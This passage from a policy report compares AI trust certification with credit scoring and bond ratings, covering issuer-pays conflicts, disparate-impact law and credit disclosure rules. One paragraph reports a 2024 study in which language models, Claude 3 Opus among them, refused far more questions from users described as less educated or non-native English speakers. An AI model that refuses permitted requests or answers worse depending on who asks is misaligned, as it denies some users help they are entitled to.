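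The Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' group, found more reassuring evidence when it studied a related question, whether lenders could use one score instead of three. In nearly 105,000 applications, 90% of randomly chosen scores fell within one fee bracket of the score the lender had used, according to HousingWire's *MBA finds minimal pricing impact from single credit score approach* (2026). But lenders that choose a score after seeing both won't choose at random, so the difference could matter more than this result suggests.

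Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have at least published FICO 10T scores for loans they acquired between 2013 and 2025, so researchers can check the effect by comparing the scores with what happened to the loans. That comparison is more useful than the scorers' competing claims. FICO, for example, says that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had both recommended only FICO 10T, but the government blacked out almost all of the analysis it released.

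### Bond issuers buy their own ratings

A lender that chooses which credit score to use for a loan it is about to sell is in much the same position as a bond issuer that chooses its rating agency. The seller benefits from a high score or rating, and the buyer takes most of the risk.

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's started charging corporate bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's switched, and its ratings rose mainly for bonds likely to bring it higher fees or a stronger conflict of interest. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, with the same risk, this is good evidence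 that the source of payment affects ratings.

The worst rating failures before 2008 involved securities built from mortgages and other debts. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA, its top grade, in 2006. Downgrades alone don't prove that Moody's had inflated the ratings, since house prices fell much further than most people had expected. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) provides stronger evidence because it compares an agency's ratings with the agency's own model. It covers 916 collateralised debt obligations, which pool debts and divide the income into safer and riskier layers. The agency often adjusted the AAA layer to be larger than its model supported. These adjustments were biggest where the model supported the smallest AAA layers,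 and the securities with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

More competition between agencies did not reliably improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as Fitch, a third agency that issuers also pay, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. But Xia (2014) found in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began to cover it. Issuers can't avoid this second opinion by switching to a more generous agency, because investors pay for it.

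### Laws that weakened or supervised ratings

Before the crisis, regulation gave investors a reason to want AAA-rated bonds even if they doubted that the ratings measured risk well. From 1975, US rules let brokerages hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and rules for banks, insurers and money market funds also came to depend on ratings.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness. It also created an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to examine each registered rating agency every year. The European Union has required rating agencies to register since 2009, and since 2011 a single EU authority has supervised them, with the power to fine them. Neither reform stopped issuers from paying for their own ratings. The US Senate had voted to have a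 board, instead of the issuer, choose the rating agency for each new structured security, but the final act called for a study first, and the SEC never set up such a system.

Making rating agencies legally liable proved difficult. Dodd-Frank exposed them to lawsuits as experts if an issuer quoted their ratings in its official offering documents. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them, which threatened to halt sales of securities whose documents had to include a rating. The SEC then allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no evidence that the act made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Apparently fearing punishment, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades.

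### AIUC's combined roles

Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. AIUC also uses an issuer-pays model, in which the developer buys the certificate to reassure customers. AIUC earns more if more developers pass, and a strict standard could drive developers to an easier certificate.

AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses. A rating agency kept its fee when a AAA security failed, but a company that insures the products it certifies should lose money when it certifies a bad one. The argument is sound if AIUC pays a substantial part of the claims. But AIUC launched in 2025 with $15 million from investors, and its policies have limits of up to $50 million per customer. One full claim could be more than three times that initial funding, so the insurers behind the policies must carry most of the risk.

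How much AIUC would lose on a claim depends on its contracts with those insurers. A company that arranges insurance usually earns a commission on the premium. Suppose AIUC earned 20% on a $100,000 premium and the customer then made a $5 million claim. If AIUC bore none of the claim, it would keep its $20,000 commission. If it bore 5%, it would pay $250,000. The insurers behind the policy would lose millions in either case, so they have a much better reason than AIUC to check the tests.

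AIUC would still suffer indirectly, because insurers that lost money on its certificates could stop backing them. This is a real incentive, but rating agencies also depended on their reputations and inflated ratings anyway when business was good. A certifier can collect fees for years before a rare failure exposes a weak standard.

The joint certification with the accountants' professional body should help, because accountants have their own rules on independence and review one another's work. But the developer can still choose and pay the auditor.

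### A proposal for independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which the Digital Trust Council published in July, proposes separating the certifier from the industry. It argues that buyers can't tell careful developers from those that merely advertise care, so careful developers can't charge more for it. Publishing more information doesn't solve this, because a developer that lists its system's weaknesses helps competitors and people who might sue it, while a rival that stays silent avoids both problems.

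The proposed framework has five requirements. It should produce standard results that buyers can compare, and judge systems in use as well as the models inside them. It should measure benefits as well as risks. An institution with no conflict of interest with the AI industry should evaluate the systems, and the results should be simple enough to influence purchases. The certificate would have several levels, each requiring stronger evidence than the last. The lowest would use records that many developers already keep, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident reports.

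Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act and the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label. Only the Swiss label got a "strong" rating for giving the market a usable signal, and none of the ten required evidence that a system actually benefits people. They chose the ten to cover different kinds of instrument, so the comparison shows what is missing better than it shows how common each gap is.

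Testing systems in use would fix a serious weakness of current AI trust scores. Measuring benefit would be harder than counting failures, because the certifier would have to estimate what would have happened without the system. For example, patients might recover faster after a hospital buys an AI system only because the hospital also hired more nurses that year.

The proposal also recognises that the industry could gain influence over certifiers. It calls for public-interest governance, open methods, outside oversight, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. But two of the schemes it cites as models, the LEED certificate for green buildings and SOC 2, charge the party that wants the certificate. If the new certifiers did the same, they would need some other protection against developers choosing whichever certifier is most lenient. Public funding or a levy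 on all developers could fund certification without letting developers choose their certifier.

### Closer to bond ratings than to credit scores

AI certification most resembles bond rating, particularly the rating of complex mortgage securities before 2008. In both, the rated party pays, can choose among scorers, and can redesign its product to reach the required grade. Banks could run an agency's model on a planned pool of loans and adjust the pool until enough of it earned a AAA rating, much as an AI developer can adjust a system until it passes a published test. Ordinary borrowers have little of this power, which is one reason FICO's conflicts with its customers have mostly been about price.

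This makes competition among AI certifiers risky if developers choose their own certifier. Under Connecticut's plan to license several verifiers, a developer could look for the most lenient one. It might also want a certificate for protection in court even if buyers learned little from it, as investors once wanted AAA ratings for their legal effect. The state could reduce this danger by assigning verifiers at random, or by requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approached and the results.

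Buyers and insurers could also pay for their own checks, as investors do with Egan-Jones. A hospital may be too small to commission one, but a group of hospitals could split the cost, and an insurer could spread it over thousands of policies. Insurers are the more promising payers because they lose money if the score is too generous and will eventually hold the claims records needed to check it. They should also ask AIUC, or any certifier that says it shares the risk, to pay a stated percentage of every claim.

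## Did credit scoring disadvantage some groups, and whom could an AI score disadvantage?

Credit managers once turned people away for being black or female. A formula that contains neither race nor sex can't do that, but it can still give some groups much lower scores than others. For decades nobody outside the industry could say how much lower, because credit files don't record race and US law generally bars lenders from asking about it, except on mortgage applications.

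### What the Federal Reserve measured

For a study that Congress ordered in 2003, the Federal Reserve used credit records it already had on 301,536 anonymous people. The credit bureau TransUnion had drawn the records in June 2003 and updated them in December 2004. The Social Security Administration supplied each person's race or ethnicity, sex, age and whether they were born abroad. This was the first national sample to combine such personal details with credit scores and repayment records over the next 18 months. Federal Reserve staff also built their own score from 19 of the 312 variables in the files, so that they could test the effect of changing its parts.

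These are the average results for TransUnion's commercial score, on a percentile scale where 50 is the middle of the population:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asian | 54.8 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 54.0 |
| Hispanic | 38.2 |
| Black | 25.6 |
| Under 30 | 34.3 |
| 62 or older | 68.1 |

Men and women had almost the same scores. When the staff allowed for age, sex, marital status and an estimate of income based on neighbourhood, the gap between white and black people shrank by more than half, and the gap between white and Hispanic people by about three quarters. The same method explained little of the gap between young and old.

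Different averages don't prove that a score is wrong, since the groups might default at different rates. The staff therefore looked for two kinds of error.

The 19 facts in the formula were not stand-ins for race. Suppose that holding a store card predicted default only because black borrowers held more store cards and, for unrelated reasons, defaulted more often. A model fitted only to white borrowers would then give store cards no weight. To check for this, the staff refitted their model using only non-Hispanic white people. They then refitted it on everyone, with an extra term to absorb the average difference between races. Neither change had much effect on anybody's score.

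They found some evidence that part of the model was acting as a stand-in for age. When they refitted the model on people aged 40 and over, or added terms for age, scores rose for older people and fell for people under 30 and recent immigrants. The ordinary model had given too little weight to the length of a person's credit history, so it scored older people slightly too low and young people too high. Removing the average age of accounts from the model would have helped the young further. Among people with clean records, it raised the scores of those under 30 by 5.4 points and of recent immigrants by 6.7, but it also discarded information that predicts default within every age group.

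The other possible error was in calibration. Within every group, people with higher scores defaulted less. But black people, single people and residents of low-income or mostly minority neighbourhoods fell seriously behind more often than their scores predicted, while Asian, married and foreign-born people did so less often than predicted. Recent immigrants did better than predicted because their short American credit records resembled those of young people, who tend to be worse risks. Loan size, interest rate and type of lender explained almost none of the racial differences.

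A lender that used one table of default rates for everyone would have expected too few defaults from black borrowers and too many from recent immigrants. This is evidence against the simplest accusation, that scores made black borrowers look riskier than they were. But black borrowers paid somewhat higher interest rates than white borrowers with similar scores, and lenders appeared to refuse them more often. The staff estimated refusals by assuming that a lender had refused credit whenever it looked at someone's file and no new account followed.

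The study has large gaps. It had no data on savings or job losses, and a separate Federal Reserve survey showed that black and Hispanic families had much less wealth and more unemployment. Someone with no savings who loses a job will probably miss payments, however careful they were before. The study also covered a good period for the economy and had repayment data only for people who had been able to borrow.

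### Can an accurate score carry past discrimination forward?

The test for racial stand-ins can show whether a formula uses race indirectly, but not why payment records differ between races. *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring on Communities of Color*, by Rice and Swesnik, who both worked for the civil rights group National Fair Housing Alliance, argues that the records themselves are a product of discrimination. In the 1930s a federal agency drew maps that marked black neighbourhoods as the worst risks, and private lenders copied its methods. Banks then stayed away from these neighbourhoods, and subprime and payday lenders moved in. Rice and Swesnik compare a borrower there to someone taking a driving test in a car with faulty brakes. The result accurately records how the person did on the test, but it is a poor guide to how they would drive a better car.

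Their best evidence is a study that matched similar low- and moderate-income borrowers who had received different mortgages. Those with subprime loans defaulted four to five times as often as those with cheaper fixed-rate loans. The study could match borrowers only on recorded traits, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap, but the gap is too large to ignore. Each default lowered the borrower's credit score.

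Credit files are also incomplete in ways that hurt some borrowers more than others. Payday lenders don't report on-time repayments to the main credit bureaus, but debt collectors often report unpaid payday loans. Some bureaus accept reports only from lenders with at least 500 or 1,000 customer files. Small community lenders can't meet that minimum, so their customers' on-time payments don't appear in those bureaus' files.

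Rice and Swesnik also argue, less convincingly, that people unfairly lose points for borrowing from finance companies, which are more common in minority neighbourhoods. The Federal Reserve tested this by adding facts about such borrowing to its model and by removing the one already there. Neither change moved any racial group's average score by more than about a point.

The Federal Reserve's results are compatible with most of the fair-housing case. A score predicts what people will do in their present circumstances, including circumstances that discrimination helped to create. A lender deciding on one loan needs that prediction. But it doesn't measure whether the circumstances are fair, and a lender that relies on it will lend less to people whose parents and grandparents could not borrow on good terms. The driving-test argument also implies the stronger claim that lenders offering good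 loans were underestimating how likely black borrowers were to repay. The Federal Reserve's figures for 2003 and 2004 don't support that claim, although they can't rule it out for borrowers whose only previous loans were bad ones.

### Thin files make noisy scores

A score can also disadvantage a group by being less accurate for its members, even if it isn't too low on average. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the records of 50 million people and data on their homes, incomes and mortgage lenders. They measured how well VantageScore 3.0, an earlier version of the credit bureaus' own score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. For rejected applicants, they looked at repayment of other debts, such as car loans.

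They measured ranking power as the chance that the score puts a randomly chosen payer above a randomly chosen defaulter. This chance was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others. They then tried to remove the difference with better models, but neither fitting a separate model to each group nor using machine learning with hundreds of facts from each file helped much. About half of the difference came from the minority and low-income applicants' files, which had fewer loans, shorter histories, less variety and more past defaults, and so contained less information for any model to use.

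Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants repay equally well, with 900 payers and 100 defaulters in each. The lender uses the same cut-off for both. In the first group, most people have long credit histories, and the score puts 95% of payers and 30% of defaulters above the cut-off. In the second, most people have thin files. The score is noisier and puts 85% of payers and 50% of defaulters above it:

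| | Long files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Payers approved | 855 | 765 |
| Payers refused | 45 | 135 |
| Defaulters approved | 30 | 50 |
| Defaulters refused | 70 | 50 |
| Default rate among those approved | 3.4% | 6.1% |

The lender refuses three times as many good payers in the second group, although the groups are equally good risks. It also sees a higher default rate among the people it accepts from that group. A lender that looked only at its own accounts might conclude that the second group is worse at repaying and raise the cut-off for them, which would turn away still more good payers. This kind of noise could explain part of what the Federal Reserve found about black borrowers, because a high score based on little information is more likely to be a mistake.

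Blattner and Nelson estimate that if scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else, the difference in mortgage approval rates would shrink by up to half. This estimate comes from a model of lenders' decisions that depends on assumptions about the shape of the errors, so it is less certain than the measured difference in ranking power. They also point out that the problem perpetuates itself, because a person whom lenders refuse this year has less of a record to show next year. The Federal Reserve had suggested adding rent, utility bills and foreign credit histories to the files, which would address the cause more directly than a new formula.

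### What disparate impact means

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact is the theory that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that didn't need them.

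A claim has three steps. The applicant first shows that a practice disproportionately hurts a protected group. The lender can then answer that the practice meets a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need about as well and do less harm to the group.

A well-tested credit score usually passes the second step. The Federal Reserve thought that a lender would probably have a sufficient business reason for the facts used in a statistically sound model, but that the model could still fail the third step if a less harmful alternative worked as well. The third step matters more with machine learning, because a lender can build hundreds of models that rank applicants almost equally well and compare how many minority applicants each one refuses.

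The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact. The Federal Reserve added the theory to its Regulation B in 1977, calling it the "effects test" and saying that Congress had intended it. In 1994 the Justice Department and other federal agencies jointly endorsed that reading. Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the act to intentional discrimination, but passed neither. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act allows disparate-impact claims, but in 2015 it allowed them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

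### The rule of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed changing Regulation B, which it had taken over from the Federal Reserve in 2011. The proposal received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The CFPB published the final rule almost unchanged on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July.

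Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under the act. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral fact as a stand-in for race, such as by rejecting applicants from certain postcodes to avoid black customers. But under the CFPB's reading, it is not liable if it rejects them because postcodes predict default, even if this harms black applicants. The rule also narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying and barred for-profit lenders from running special credit programmes that select borrowers by race, national origin or sex.

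The CFPB mainly argues from the text of the act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. It reads that phrase as referring to a lender's reasons, not the results of its decisions. In its view, earlier regulators should have relied on the words Congress enacted instead of committee reports. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes a second argument, based on the Constitution. A lender that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may adjust its decisions by race, which the Supreme Court has become much less willing to allow.

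The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) replies that *Griggs* itself used the words "on the basis of" when it described the barriers employers had to remove, and that a Senate report on the credit act cited *Griggs*. Congress later amended the act several times without changing the effects test, which the plaintiffs take as approval. They also object that the CFPB allowed 32 days for comments on the rule, over Thanksgiving, and say it never properly weighed the costs. They add that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully.

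The plaintiffs' argument from the credit act's history is stronger than their argument from its text. The phrase they quote comes from the Court's opinion in *Griggs*. The employment statute the Court interpreted there also forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the credit act has no such wording. In the 2015 housing case, the Court relied on similar wording in the Fair Housing Act. But in that case the Court also treated Congress's long acceptance of lower-court rulings as evidence of a law's meaning, which helps the plaintiffs.

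In Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), lawyers who follow the industry expect the lower courts to allow disparate-impact claims and the Supreme Court to be sceptical. They suspect that the government wanted a lawsuit for this reason. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

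Two of the plaintiffs in the first suit are companies that help lenders check their models for unequal effects. The companies say they have lost work because lenders now want fewer checks. They have a financial interest in the outcome, but if they are right, the rule changed what lenders do before any court decided whether it was valid.

### What the rule left in place

Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages, because a CFPB rule can't change the Fair Housing Act. For credit cards and car loans, they can ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's view of a statute. They can also use state law. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center guide for consumers' lawyers, reports that every state except Mississippi has its own law on credit discrimination, though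 not all cover disparate impact. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that the state's law may cover it.

Lenders are fighting some of the state rules too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. A national lender could therefore face opposite demands in two states. It would probably be cheaper for the lender to keep checking one model for the whole country than to build one for each set of rules.

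### Small developers and thin records

An AI trust score could hurt two groups, the developers it rates and the people who use their systems, and different laws protect each group. Small developers could lose sales because they can't afford the score or haven't been in business long enough to earn a good one. Users could suffer if a good average score hides poor results for people like them.

Much of the cost of an audit does not depend on the company's size. A certificate that cost $100,000 a year would take 10% of a software developer's revenue if it had $1 million in sales, but 0.01% if it had $1 billion. Financial audits show a similar but less extreme pattern, because a large company has more to audit. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that listed companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth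 more than $1 billion paid $0.13. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from an outside audit of their financial controls.

An exemption would help a small AI developer less than it helps a listed company, which can still sell its shares without the audit. A developer without a certificate loses the customers who insist on one. Sharing the cost of certification is more promising, for example through a platform such as ElevenLabs, which already meets many of AIUC-1's requirements for the companies that build on it. The developer would then depend on the platform, because it would have to earn the certificate again if it moved.

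Small developers also have the equivalent of a thin credit file. Suppose two products have each gone a year without causing a claim, one in 100 deployments and the other in 10,000. By the 3 ÷ n rule, an insurer can conclude only that the yearly claim rate is probably below 3% for the first and below 0.03% for the second. An insurer that charged for the worst plausible case would charge the smaller developer a hundred times as much per deployment, although neither product has caused a claim. Pooled data would help, as it does for borrowers. If both products use the same underlying model, the record of the more widely deployed one is some evidence about the other.

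Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, fit the present certificates badly. The publisher may earn nothing from each use, so it has little reason to pay for an audit. It can't see how people use the model, so it has no activity logs to show an auditor. A certificate for the original model would not apply to a version that a customer has retrained. These problems are not evidence that open-weight models are less reliable. The models also have one advantage, because a scorer can run them on its own computers and keep its test questions secret.

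Discrimination law offers these developers almost nothing, because it covers unequal treatment by race, sex and similar characteristics, not high costs to companies. Competition law could help if large developers rigged a standard. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, and the meeting voted by a margin of four to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied. A standard that is merely expensive to meet would be much harder to challenge. The EU's AI Act deals with cost more directly by requiring the bodies that assess high-risk systems to set lower fees for small companies.

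### A good average can hide bad results

Suppose a customer-service system handles 90% of its requests in English and succeeds at 98% of them. The other 10% are in a language it knows less well, and it succeeds at 80%. Its overall success rate is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%.

The system would pass a test that required 95% success. But the second group's requests fail ten times as often as English requests, and they account for more than half of all failures (2.0% of all requests, against 1.8% for English). At a hospital where half the patients speak the second language, the success rate would be 89%, and the hospital could not have learned this from the certificate.

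Researchers have measured gaps of this size in several kinds of system. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered 85.5% of the questions correctly on a broad knowledge test in English and 62.0% in Telugu, a language with more than 80 million speakers. OpenAI translated the questions by machine, so translation errors may explain some of the difference. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from five large American companies on recorded interviews. The systems got 35% of words wrong for black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

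A language model can answer the same question differently depending on what it is told about the user. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara reported in 2024 that three models gave worse answers to some users when given a short description of them. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from users described as less educated and not native speakers of English, compared with 3.6% when it had no description. Some of the questions came from TruthfulQA, so the results bear directly on truthfulness scores. An average score can hide differences this large between users. Developers have since replaced all three models, so a buyer would need new measurements to know how large the differences are today.

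A scorer is in a better position to find such gaps than the Federal Reserve was. The Federal Reserve needed another agency's records to learn who was in its sample, and it couldn't see how the same person would have fared with a different background. A tester can give a system the same request in twenty languages, or in several dialects, and compare the results. But this requires many tests. A tester needs about 300 results with no failures to conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Reaching that conclusion separately for each of twenty languages takes about 6,000, slightly more than AIUC ran in total on ElevenLabs' agents.

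More testing of this kind would protect users but make certification more expensive, which would burden small developers most. A scorer could reduce this conflict by asking each developer which languages and uses it wants covered, and certifying only those. A small company that sells to Spanish-speaking clinics would then pay only for Spanish testing, and a buyer with Telugu-speaking patients would know to choose another product or test this one itself.

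A user's legal protection depends on what an organisation uses the system for. If a mortgage lender's AI system misreads applications from one ethnic group, the Fair Housing Act allows a disparate-impact claim. A credit card applicant would need a court willing to accept such a claim or a state law that allows one. Employees and job applicants are better protected, because Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into employment law in 1991, so an agency can't remove it by changing a regulation. These laws apply mainly to the lender or employer that makes the decision. They give that organisation a reason to ask for results by group, but they don't require the scorer to publish any.

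American discrimination law protects people by national origin, not by language, so a user who gets worse answers in Telugu has to show that discrimination by language amounts to discrimination by national origin. Someone who merely gets bad advice from a general chatbot usually has no discrimination claim, though consumer protection law may apply if the developer advertised that the product worked equally well for everyone. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but after July's delay this duty won't start before December 2027.

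## What did disclosure law achieve, and what would it require for AI scores?

Discrimination law protects people only from certain kinds of unfair treatment, but credit disclosure law gives rights to everyone with a credit file. It imposes four duties, which American lawmakers created in stages between 1970 and 2010:

| Duty | What a borrower can get | When it became law |
|---|---|---|
| Show the data | The contents of their credit file | 1970, and free once a year under an act of 2003 |
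| Correct errors | An investigation of any entry they dispute | 1970, with a 30-day deadline under an act of 1996 |
| Give reasons | The main reasons for a refusal or for worse terms | 1976 |
| Show the score | The number, and what lowered it | 2000 in California, 2003 and 2010 nationally |

### Borrowers could see their files but not their scores

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 made credit bureaus tell people what was in their files and investigate entries they disputed. A lender that refused someone because of a credit report also had to name the bureau that supplied it. The lender's notice must now explain that the person can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it, as the FTC told the Senate Commerce Committee.

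In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give applicants the reasons for adverse decisions, in a statement called an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, the reasons must be specific, such as high card balances or a short credit history, so a lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

None of this gave borrowers their scores. Under the U.S. Code, the duty to disclose a file still does not extend to "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". Yet a credit report can look fine to its owner and still produce a poor score. Consumer Reports (2001) gave the example of homebuyers who lost points for having only one credit card or for paying cash for their last car. They had no error to dispute, and nothing in their reports indicated a problem.

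### E-Loan's six weeks

On 22 February 2000, E-Loan, an online mortgage broker, began showing people their FICO scores for free, but it stopped on 7 April. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit Scores as Important as Ever but Harder to Get* (2000), Fair Isaac had enforced clauses in its contracts with the credit bureaus that barred E-Loan from giving scores to anyone who asked. Equifax then cut off E-Loan's data.

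Fair Isaac said that people should learn their scores only from a lender considering their application. In a letter to a California legislator, the company argued that only a lender could explain how a score fitted into its decision, and that disclosure by the bureaus would cause more confusion and frustration. E-Loan's website had explained to the newspaper's columnist what might have lowered her score, while her mortgage broker had only told her that it was great.

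Fair Isaac also worried that people who knew what counted might game the score by paying on time for a few months before applying for a loan and then lapsing. The columnist replied that most people need credit repeatedly, so they would have reason to keep up good habits. She added that secrecy did harm too. Readers had written to her, proud of having closed several credit cards at once to improve their scores, when doing so often lowers them.

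Fair Isaac lost the argument within months. The *Credit score disclosure timeline, 1996-2005*, kept by a campaigner, records that California's Senate passed a disclosure bill by 32 votes to 1 on 25 May. On 7 June Freddie Mac called on Fair Isaac and the bureaus to make sure borrowers could get and interpret their scores. The next day, Fannie Mae announced that its software would stop relying on the FICO score.

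California's law, which took effect in July 2001, required mortgage lenders to give applicants their scores for free and let other consumers buy theirs from a bureau for a small fee. American Banker's *Bureaus' Shift on Scores May Signal National Disclosure Law* reports that Fair Isaac, which had resisted disclosure, had already decided to stop making its customers promise to keep scores secret. Two of the three bureaus planned to sell scores to consumers nationwide. Fair Isaac had also begun making money from disclosure through a website that charged $8 to explain a score.

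E-Loan gained less than its rivals. More than a year after the cut-off, it still couldn't show FICO scores to anyone who asked, so it offered another company's approximation for free, according to American Banker's *E-Loan Offers Free Credit Scores as Sub for Fair, Isaac*.

### The acts of 2003 and 2010

The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 extended much of California's law to the whole country. It also gave everyone a free report from each national bureau once a year, and it required lenders to tell borrowers who got worse terms than other people that something in their credit report had affected those terms. These borrowers had often received no notice before, because lenders hadn't refused them. The FTC and the Federal Reserve didn't publish the detailed rules until January 2010.

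The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required lenders to include the score they had used, both in this warning and in an adverse action notice, from 21 July 2011 (Federal Reserve, 2011). The notice must also state the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the applicant's score, plus the number of recent credit enquiries if that was also a factor.

Most of the formula remained secret. A borrower can learn that high balances lowered their score, but not by how many points or what score the lender required. The score a borrower buys may also differ from the one a lender sees. The FTC has warned consumers that nobody has "one, universal 'credit score'", since lenders use many models.

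The right to correct errors covers the data more than the score. Under the California Civil Code, a bureau that sells another company's score doesn't have to explain the score further or process a dispute about it, as long as the bureau names the developer. A borrower can make the bureau remove a late payment that never happened, but can't argue that a real one lowered the score too much.

A third kind of error occurs in the calculation itself. For about three weeks in 2022, a coding mistake at Equifax changed some of the scores it sent to lenders. Equifax said fewer than 300,000 people's scores had moved by 25 points or more. Those people could not have found the mistake by checking their credit reports.

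### How many reports were wrong?

The 2003 act also ordered the FTC to measure the accuracy of credit reports. In the FTC's main study, which it sent to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from all three bureaus with a study associate's help and disputed any errors that might affect their scores. The FTC sent the reports with possible errors to FICO for rescoring, then compared the original reports and scores with those from after the disputes.

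About 26% of the volunteers found a possible error that mattered, and 21% got a report changed, according to Claims Journal's *Five Percent of Consumers Had Credit Report Errors* (2013). About 5% of the volunteers had their score rise enough after a correction that a lender might have offered them a lower interest rate. If the same share held for the roughly 225 million people with files at a national bureau, about 11 million were at risk of paying too much.

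The credit industry preferred to count reports instead of people. The Utah Legislature's *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports* shows the FTC's result in this form, with 97.8% of reports free of an error large enough to change the price of a loan. Both figures are correct. Each person has three reports, so if serious errors struck 2.2% of reports independently, the share of people with at least one would be

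1 − 0.978³ ≈ 6.5%.

The actual figure was about 5% of people, because some had serious errors in more than one report. Mortgage lenders typically check all three reports, so the figure for people is more useful to a homebuyer.

People who suspect a mistake may be more likely to volunteer for the study, which would make the error rate look too high. The study also missed most errors that help people, such as a missing debt, because people have no reason to dispute them.

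### How well do disputes work now?

Few people use the dispute process without help. The Utah comparison cites a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimate, also from 2012, that 1.3% to 3.9% of people with active credit had disputed anything with a bureau. The FTC's volunteers disputed far more often after someone reviewed their reports with them.

Winning a dispute can be hard. A bureau usually reduces the complaint to a short code and sends it to the lender that supplied the entry. If the lender confirms the entry, the bureau generally keeps it. In 2015 the FTC reported on a follow-up with 121 of its volunteers whose disputes had ended without the change they wanted. It found that 84 still believed at least one disputed item was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up. Some of the 84 were probably mistaken, since the other 37 had come to accept the original entry.

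Recent evidence suggests the problems continue. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Equifax $15 million for failures including ignoring documents people had sent in and letting deleted errors return to their files. In 2024 Consumer Reports asked more than 4,000 volunteers to check their reports, and 44% said they had found a mistake, though unlike the FTC's study, this one did not verify the claims. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents consumers, told California's financial regulator in February that the industry still had "significant problems and abuses". It asked the state to register and examine the bureaus, whose federal supervisor had cut back its inspections in 2025.

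So the law has been much better at letting people see their files than at getting errors corrected. Showing a file costs a bureau almost nothing, but investigating an error properly takes staff time, and the person who complains isn't the bureau's main customer.

### What happened when people saw their scores

The best evidence on showing people their scores is an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, reported in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021). Sallie Mae, the lender that took part in the study, sent some borrowers quarterly emails saying they could log in and view their FICO scores. Borrowers who got the emails made fewer late payments than those who didn't, and their scores rose. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores.

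The average effect was small, partly because it includes everyone who got an email and never looked. But emails cost little to send, and the lender chose who got them at random, so differences between careful and careless borrowers can't explain the result. The result is also evidence against Fair Isaac's fear in 2000. The borrowers made fewer late payments, which are what the score is meant to predict, so they didn't just gain points through a trick.

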